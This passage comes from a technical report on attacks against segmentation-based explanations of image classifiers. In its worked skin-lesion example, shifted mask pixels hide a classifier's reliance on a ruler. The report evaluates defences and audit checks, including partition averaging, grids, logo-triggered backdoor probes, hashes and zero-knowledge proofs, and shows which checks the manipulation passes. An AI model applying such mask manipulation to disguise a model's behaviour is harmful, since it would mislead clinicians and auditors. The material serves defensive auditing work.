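With photographs, the defender has to estimate the directions in which real images vary. For the simple images of MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training data. For CIFAR-10, they needed an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, which took about 48 hours to train on four graphics processors. They describe the same step for ImageNet as challenging and computationally demanding. They also trained models specifically to manipulate the corrected explanations and found this considerably harder than manipulating the usual ones.

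The correction works on gradients and on scores that an explainer traces backwards through the network. It does not apply directly to LIME and SHAP, which compare predictions for partly hidden images. It also assumes that the explained model has been manipulated, whereas an attack on the masks does not change that model.

SPECTRA is a training method for protecting concept bottleneck models against attacks on their concept estimates. According to Sridhar's formula, training can increase the smallest change that flips a label by widening the margin between the classes or by making their coefficients more similar. But a more robust prediction does not guarantee a more robust explanation, because an attacker could still change the concept estimates in ways that cancel out in every class score.

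### Averaging over several partitions

If the masks are the weak point, the software could divide the photograph in several ways, score each partition, and average the results for each object. For a linear model with a fixed replacement colour, the average score of object $j$ is

$$\bar w_j = \sum_u q_{u}\,c_u,$$

where $c_u$ is the contribution of pixel $u$ and $q_u$ is the share of partitions that include the pixel in the object's mask. If an attacker moves a group of pixels in only one of $K$ partitions, the object's average score changes by only $1/K$ of their contribution.

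In the skin example, the attack moves pixels worth 0.15 from the ruler to the lesion. The table shows the scores averaged over five partitions that were identical before the attack.

| Partitions in which the pixels move | Ruler | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The ruler keeps its lead if the attacker controls one of the five partitions, but not two. The original gap of 0.10 shrinks by 0.30 times the share of partitions in which the pixels move, so the order reverses when that share exceeds a third. If the explainer used the median instead of the mean, the attacker would have to control three of the five partitions, but the medians may not add up to the prediction.

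This dilution works well against a single compromised segmenter. It is less reliable against an altered photograph, because every segmenter receives the same altered pixels. Suppose all five partitions come from SLIC, with compactness settings of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. For the pixel at a blurred edge discussed earlier, with a lightness of 48 between centres of 40 and 60, the changes needed to move it across the border are:

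| Compactness setting | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in lightness needed | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

A budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 3, so the pixel moves in two of the five partitions. If all 40 border pixels behaved like this one, the attack would put the lesion ahead. If we averaged over only the two lowest settings, the pixels would move in every partition and averaging would give no protection. At a sharp edge, few pixels would be close enough to a tie for the attack to work.

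Combining different kinds of segmenter should help more than combining several versions of one, though no experiment described here tests this. The pattern that Wang and colleagues trained on SAM 3 also disrupted SAM 3.1, so those two models could fail together. SLIC and SAM respond to an image so differently that moving the same border in both should be harder. An informed attacker would optimise against all the segmenters together, which might make each mask less exact, as happened when Zheng and colleagues attacked SAM with many prompts at once.

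Averaging also requires more computation. With 1,000 partly hidden copies for each partition, five partitions require 5,000 predictions. The software must also work out which masks represent the same object, which is difficult if one segmenter merges the ruler with the skin. If every segmenter merges them, the average hides the ruler as much as a single partition would.

### Threats that these defences don't address

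Most of these defences assume that the attacker alters the photograph and that everyone else is honest. The table also shows how they apply to the other threats. Its entries are inferred from how each defence works, except for those based on the results already described.

| Defence | Altered photograph | Replaced masks | Self-interested provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the segmenter on attacked images | Some protection | None | None |
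| Certified segmentation | Guarantee for small changes | None | None |
| Smoothing the explained model | Some protection for gradient explanations | None | None |
| Averaging explainers | Some protection for pixel explanations | None if they share the masks | None |
| Correction by Anders and colleagues | Not designed for it | None | Helps only if the provider altered the explained model |
| Averaging over partitions | Depends on how differently the segmenters respond | Helps if the attacker can replace only a few sets | None if the provider chooses the partitions |

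A robust segmenter doesn't stop an attacker who replaces the stored masks after segmentation. Averaging over five partitions helps only if they are stored separately, because someone who can edit one file in a folder can probably edit all five. A provider that wants to hide something can choose settings that help conceal it, disable a defence, or select five segmenters that all merge the ruler with the skin, so someone else has to control the defences against the provider.

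None of the defence experiments described here tests a segmentation-based explanation from end to end. A higher average IoU under attack does not show that the ruler would still score higher than the lesion. A direct test would have to measure how often an attacker who knows the defence can still reverse the order of the scores, and how often the defence itself reverses it on unaltered photographs. A robust segmenter is of little use if its ordinary errors move the same 40 pixels.

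## How can an explanation be checked before anyone relies on it?

Defences can fail, and a dishonest provider can switch them off, so a hospital or an auditor also needs ways to test a finished explanation. The most common tests reuse the explanation's own masks, so they are of little help when those masks have been manipulated.

### The usual checks pass

In the skin photograph, moving 40 pixels from the ruler's segment to the lesion's lowered the ruler's score from 0.45 to 0.30 and raised the lesion's from 0.35 to 0.50. The total stayed at 1.00, so adding up the scores would not detect the change.

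A deletion test also passes, as the table shows.

| Masks hidden | Prediction left with the original masks | Prediction left with the altered masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The highest-scoring mask | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| The two highest-scoring masks | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the deletion test, the prediction falls faster with the altered masks. If each hidden mask counts as one equal step, the area under the curve is 0.40 with the altered masks and 0.42 with the original ones. A lower area is better, so the manipulated explanation looks slightly more faithful than the original. It also scores better on the insertion test, with 0.60 against 0.58. If the horizontal axis shows the hidden area instead, the original explanation scores better on the deletion test, but only by 0.002.

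For a linear model, the deletion test can't detect a manipulated mask. Hiding the pixels in any mask lowers the prediction by exactly the mask's score, so even a random set of pixels would pass. In a deep network the drop and the score can differ, but the difference comes from sampling noise and interactions between regions, and doesn't show whether the mask fits the object. A check for manipulated masks therefore has to use regions from another source.

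### Using a different partition

An auditor could run a second segmenter on the photograph. If it returned the original masks, the ruler would again rank above the lesion, contradicting the explanation under review. The scores alone don't show which set of masks is right, so the auditor can compare the two sets, find the 40 pixels assigned to different segments, and zoom in to see whether they show ruler or skin.

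A finer partition can expose the problem without a second segmenter. The 40 pixels contribute 0.15, or 0.00375 each. The other 800 pixels in the altered lesion mask contribute 0.35, or about 0.00044 each. About 5 per cent of the mask therefore accounts for 30 per cent of its score.

The auditor can use a plain grid to locate the pixels to examine without knowing in advance where they are. Suppose the strip is one pixel wide and 40 pixels long, and the other contributions are evenly spread. In a grid of 5-by-5-pixel squares, the strip runs through eight squares that each score about 0.028, compared with about 0.011 for an ordinary square in the ruler or the lesion. With 10-by-10 squares, the strip's squares score about 1.7 times as much as ordinary ones, down from 2.5 times. The grid's borders don't depend on the colours in the photograph, so an attacker can't move them by altering the image.

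The edge of a lesion may be a legitimate basis for a classification, so a cluster of high scores along a border doesn't prove manipulation. In a deep network, hiding 25 pixels may change the prediction too little to measure reliably. More masks also require more altered copies of the photograph, but the auditor can save computation by using small squares only near the border in question.

Another check is to move that border and recalculate the scores. Moving it one pixel further into the ruler changes each score by about 0.02, but moving it one pixel back towards the lesion reverses the ranking. A ranking that depends on a single row of pixels is unreliable even if nobody has tampered with it. Nobody appears to have tested these checks against an attack on masks, so only the arithmetic supports them.

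### Letting a person draw the regions

*LIMEcraft* presents software that lets the user supply the regions, either by drawing outlines on the photograph or by uploading masks, such as lesion outlines from a medical dataset. A clustering algorithm then divides the areas inside and outside the outlines separately, so no superpixel crosses an outline.

The user can also recolour, move, rotate, enlarge or remove a selected area. After a removal, the software fills the gap to match its surroundings. It then shows how the class probabilities have changed. This tests the classifier's response to an object without relying on the provider's masks.

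*LIMEcraft* demonstrates these edits on a skin-lesion classifier with seven classes and an accuracy of 64.6 per cent. The classifier labelled one photograph as a melanocytic nevus, or mole, with a probability of 54.8 per cent. Recolouring the lesion changed the label to a benign keratosis-like lesion, with a probability of 99.8 per cent. Enlarging the lesion lowered the probability of a mole by only 8.5 percentage points, but this made melanoma the most probable class.

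Removing hair from the picture also made melanoma the most probable class and reduced the probability of a mole to 33.5 per cent, yet *LIMEcraft* describes the effect as not drastic. Such a test evidently depends on who interprets it, and the paper recommends leaving the interpretation to a specialist in the field.

In the skin example, a doctor could outline the ruler, remove it and see how much the prediction changes. It might not fall by exactly 0.45, because the software fills the gap with something other than the explainer's replacement colour. A hand-drawn outline can also be wrong by a pixel, and a user who wants a particular result can draw the outline to get it. The person who draws it should therefore be independent of the provider.

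Photographing the patient again without the ruler would be even better. If the prediction drops to about 0.55, the classifier was relying on the ruler, whatever the masks show. The doctor should take several photographs with and without the ruler, because changes in light and angle can also affect the prediction.

### Testing what the segmenter responds to

If a segmenter reports a lesion, hiding the lesion should change its response, and hiding an empty corner should not. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) used this idea to audit concept-based explanations. They tested two systems on photographs of the retina, MedSAM (a version of SAM for medical images) and Qwen2.5-VL (a model that answers questions about pictures). Both reported on three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc.

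The audit divides each photograph into about seven superpixels and makes 50 copies with different superpixels blacked out. For each copy, it records how far the system's response for each concept shifts from its response to the complete photograph. It then trains a surrogate model to predict these shifts from which superpixels are blacked out, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The superpixels come from SLIC, not MedSAM, so the audit doesn't reuse the masks it is checking.

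The evaluation covered 40 photographs, ten from each of four datasets. The results varied by concept and by system:

- **Predictability:** The surrogate explained about 85 per cent of the variation in MedSAM's responses and 51 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL.
- **Response to relevant evidence:** For blood vessels, Qwen2.5-VL's response shifted more when the audit hid more of the relevant evidence, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 and statistically significant results on all four datasets. For MedSAM, only three or four of the twelve combinations of concept and dataset gave a significant result, depending on how the audit weighted the copies.
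- **Response to irrelevant marks:** Adding a date hardly changed MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc, which overlapped with the originals by 0.96 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a hospital logo reduced the overlap for blood vessels to between 0.25 and 0.43.

A company could use a logo as the trigger for a backdoor, so an auditor could check for one by adding logos to images and removing them. But a changed explanation would not prove that someone had installed a backdoor, because logos also changed explanations in the logo experiment, which involved no attacker. The auditor would also have to guess the right trigger.

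The superpixels are too coarse to detect a small border shift. Dividing the skin photograph into seven superpixels would give each about 1,430 pixels, almost as many as the ruler and the lesion combined. The audit also reruns the segmenter, so it would not cover masks that somebody edited afterwards. Mollapour and colleagues did not test manipulated masks, and they caution that their results don't prove that a concept caused a model's output.

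They had also planned to include Google's Gemini, but the large number of altered photographs appeared to trigger Google's safety or usage restrictions. An auditor of a commercial model may therefore need the provider's permission to run enough tests, which is a problem if the provider is under suspicion.

### A guarantee with a narrow meaning

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) presents a method with a statistical guarantee. The method selects a region of the picture that should be enough on its own for the classifier to return the same label. The user chooses the confidence level of the guarantee, for example 95 per cent.

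The method needs a set of calibration images and the explainer's scores for them. For each image, it finds the highest threshold at which the classifier still gives the original label using only the parts that score above it. It then chooses a common threshold low enough for about 95 per cent of the calibration images. For a new image, it keeps every part that scores above the common threshold and replaces the rest with a neutral value. One version keeps or replaces whole SLIC superpixels.

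The guarantee covers only the label. Suppose the skin classifier returns "malignant" when its score is at least 0.45. With the original masks, the ruler alone just reaches that threshold, while the lesion alone scores 0.35. With the altered masks, the lesion scores 0.50 because its mask now contains an influential piece of the ruler. A sufficiency test would therefore accept the manipulated lesion mask.

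The selected region can also be too large to explain much. With superpixels and the explainer FastSHAP, the average region at 95 per cent confidence covered 24 per cent of the picture on a dataset of ten animal classes, but 95 per cent on a dataset of flowers. The classifier returned the same label for 93 per cent of the test images on both datasets, slightly below the target, and for 90.5 per cent on photographs of pets.

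The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image are independent samples from the same source. An attacker who alters one photograph after calibration breaks this assumption, because that photograph no longer comes from the same source. If a provider manipulates every image in the same way, including those used for calibration, the assumption may still hold, and the guarantee would then be valid for the manipulated system. These are inferences from the method, which Alkhatib and Lowry did not test against deliberate attacks.

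### The limits of automatic comparison

An auditor with thousands of explanations would like a number for picking out the suspicious ones. A common choice is the overlap between the highlighted region and the object in the picture. Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, tested whether this overlap changes when someone attacks the classifier.

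Nur and Sadat used 189 ImageNet photographs and the network EfficientNetV2B0. They outlined the main object in each photograph with SAM and kept only the photographs whose outlines looked accurate. They then altered the photographs to make the classifier fail, with a perturbation budget of 2.5 per cent. The table shows the classifier's accuracy and the average IoU between the object and the top 15 per cent of pixels in each explanation. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are gradient-based explainers.

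| Photographs | Accuracy (%) | Grad-CAM IoU (%) | SmoothGrad IoU (%) | LIME IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.94 | 34.66 | 19.83 | 24.78 |
| Attacked in one step | 58.73 | 33.67 | 19.63 | 24.57 |
| Attacked in ten steps | 45.50 | 32.75 | 19.46 | 24.63 |

The stronger attack halved the accuracy, but the overlap between LIME's explanation and the object changed by less than a quarter of a point. A second measure, based on the squared differences between explanation and object, also barely changed. Nur and Sadat conclude that these measures may not be sensitive enough to reveal an attack.

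Nur and Sadat compared each explanation with the object, not with the explanation of the unaltered photograph, so their result does not show that the explanations stayed the same. For example, suppose an object covers 100 pixels and an explanation highlights 50, 30 of them on the object. The IoU is 30/120, or 0.25. A second explanation that highlights 30 other pixels of the object and 20 other pixels of the background would have the same IoU, even though the two explanations share no pixels.

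Checking overlap with the expected object can even favour a false explanation. In the skin photograph, the accurate explanation ranks the ruler first, which has no overlap with the lesion, while the manipulated explanation ranks the lesion first, with an IoU of 0.95. Anyone choosing between them by overlap would pick the manipulated one, because they would be assuming that the classifier relies on the object people consider important.

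Comparing several explainers avoids that assumption, but explainers often disagree even without manipulation. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 workshop paper, Somani and Prasad applied a range of explainers to the same ResNet-50 classifier. On the Pascal VOC collection of everyday photographs, the average IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4. A check that flagged this level of disagreement would flag many explanations that nobody had manipulated.

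Somani and Prasad treat agreement between explainers as a sign of stability, not proof that an explanation is correct. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the explainers use the same masks, as LIME and Kernel SHAP can. An explainer that scores pixels offers a more independent comparison. In the linear skin example, integrated gradients would assign the 40 border pixels their full contribution of 0.15. Garreau and Mardaoui found that adding up such pixel scores only roughly reproduces LIME's ranking in large networks, so a small discrepancy would be hard to interpret.

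Whether highlighted background counts as an error also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Somani and Prasad want explanations that help to outline objects, so they count it as one. But they also cite evidence that explanations of medical images have highlighted patches, bubbles and ruler marks. For an auditor, a highlighted ruler may be the most valuable finding, and a measure that penalises it would hide the classifier's possible reliance on the ruler.

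### Holding a provider to its choices

The checks described so far work best when the auditor can run the software independently. If the provider runs it, the auditor also needs evidence that the provider did not change the procedure to get a better explanation.

The provider should therefore declare the segmenter, its version, all settings and any text prompts before seeing the audit photographs. In the earlier invented example, a company with 50 settings had a 92 per cent chance of finding one that hid the ruler in a given photograph. Committing to one setting in advance reduces the chance to 5 per cent. This protection fails if the company already knows a setting that merges small objects with the skin in most photographs. The auditor should therefore choose the setting, or draw it at random from a list both sides have approved.

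The next step is to make later edits detectable. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one pixel of a mask produces a different one. The software could calculate hashes of the photograph, the segmenter's weights, the settings and the masks, and send them immediately to a log that the provider can't rewrite. If an engineer later moved 40 pixels, the edited mask would no longer match the logged hash. But if the engineer edited the mask before the software calculated the hash, the log would contain the false mask's hash, and the two would match. The software therefore has to calculate the hash as part of the segmentation step.

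The auditor can close part of that gap by independently running the declared segmenter on the original photograph, comparing the masks with those in the log, and recalculating the scores. Small differences in hardware or software may change a few pixels without any manipulation, so requiring an exact match may be too strict. But accepting any mask with an IoU of at least 0.90 would be too lenient, because both altered masks in the skin example would pass. It would be safer to calculate the scores with both sets of masks and investigate whenever the order changes.

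The provider might blame a discrepancy on the random sampling that most explainers use. *Verified SHAP* (2026) introduces an algorithm that calculates exact Shapley values for neural networks, or provable bounds on them if it stops early. If the bounds for the ruler were 0.44 and 0.46, the provider could not blame sampling for a value of 0.30. But exact values don't protect against wrong masks, because 0.30 is the exact value for the altered masks.

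If the auditor doesn't have time to recompute every explanation, they can check a random sample. If a company manipulated 30 of 100 explanations and the auditor checked ten, the chance of finding at least one manipulated explanation would be about 98 per cent. With only five manipulated explanations, it would be about 42 per cent. The auditor should select the sample after the company has submitted all its results, so that the company can't submit honest explanations only where it expects a check.

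These measures are standard precautions applied to a new problem. No experiment described in this report tests them on segmentation masks, so their value here is only inferred.

### Proving that the software followed the procedure

Recomputing an explanation requires access to the model, which many companies keep secret. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a company can instead prove that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) is a system that does this for LIME.

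The company first publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, which conceals them but prevents the company from replacing them later. The company can also commit to LIME's settings or make them public. For every input, it then returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

The company must not be able to choose random samples that suit it. It therefore commits to one random number in advance, and the customer supplies another with each input. The system generates the samples from both numbers, so neither side controls them.

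Repeating LIME's whole regression inside the proof would take too much computation. The proof instead establishes that the submitted coefficients $w$ are close to the best ones, $w^*$. If $l$ is the quantity that the regression minimises, optimisation theory supplies a value $g$ that can't exceed the minimum $l(w^*)$. It follows that

$$l(w) - l(w^*) \le l(w) - g.$$

If the right-hand side is small, the submitted coefficients must be nearly optimal, and the customer doesn't need to know $w^*$.

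Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three tables of financial and census data with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units each, and LIME used 300 samples. On a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first searches for the nearest input with a different label took 4.85 minutes per proof.

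There appears to be no equivalent for segmentation-based explanations of images. Such a system would have to prove the classifier's response to hundreds of partly masked photographs and, if the segmenter is also secret, the segmentation itself. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that existing systems are still slow to create proofs and that memory limits the size of the models and inputs they can handle. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs for AI models, and that proofs for the largest models cost far too much to be commercially viable. Image classifiers are usually much smaller, but an explanation requires many predictions instead of one.

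A public segmenter would reduce the work. The auditor could run it and give the provider a hash of the masks. The proof would then only have to cover the classifier and the explainer, using exactly those masks. This is a possible design, not a published result.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the provider ran the stated procedure. Yadav and colleagues point out that their system can't detect a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. The proof would also still be valid if the agreed settings merged the ruler with the skin, the segmenter contained a backdoor, or someone had altered the photograph before it entered the system. Someone therefore has to judge separately whether the partition is fair.

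### Which check helps against which attack?

The table matches the checks to the four entry points. All entries except the one marked "tested" are inferences from how each check works. The last column describes the experiments behind each check, none of which involved an attack on an explanation's masks.

| Check | Altered photograph | Edited masks | Convenient settings | Compromised segmenter | Experiments |
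|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores, or deletion test with the same masks | No | No | No | No | None against manipulated masks |
| Independent or finer partition | Yes, if the new borders don't follow the altered colours | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a different segmenter or a grid | None against manipulated masks |
| Drawing regions and removing objects | Yes, if the prediction still depends on the same object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Edits to a skin-lesion photograph, no attacker |
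| ConceptSMILE | Large errors only | No | Large errors only | Large errors, if the trigger is present | 40 retinal photographs, no attacker |
| Conformal explainers | No | No | No | No | Six image datasets, no attacker |
| Overlap with the expected object | Barely changed (tested, with attacks on the prediction) | No | No | No | 189 photographs |
| Settings fixed in advance | No | No | Partly | No | None |
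| Hashes and logs | Only changes after the hash | Only changes after the hash | Only later changes to the settings | Only if someone replaces the declared weights | None for masks |
| Recomputation with the declared segmenter | Only with the original photograph | Yes | No | No, if the declared weights contain the backdoor | None for masks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Only if it covers the segmentation or uses the auditor's masks | No | No | Small models on tabular data |
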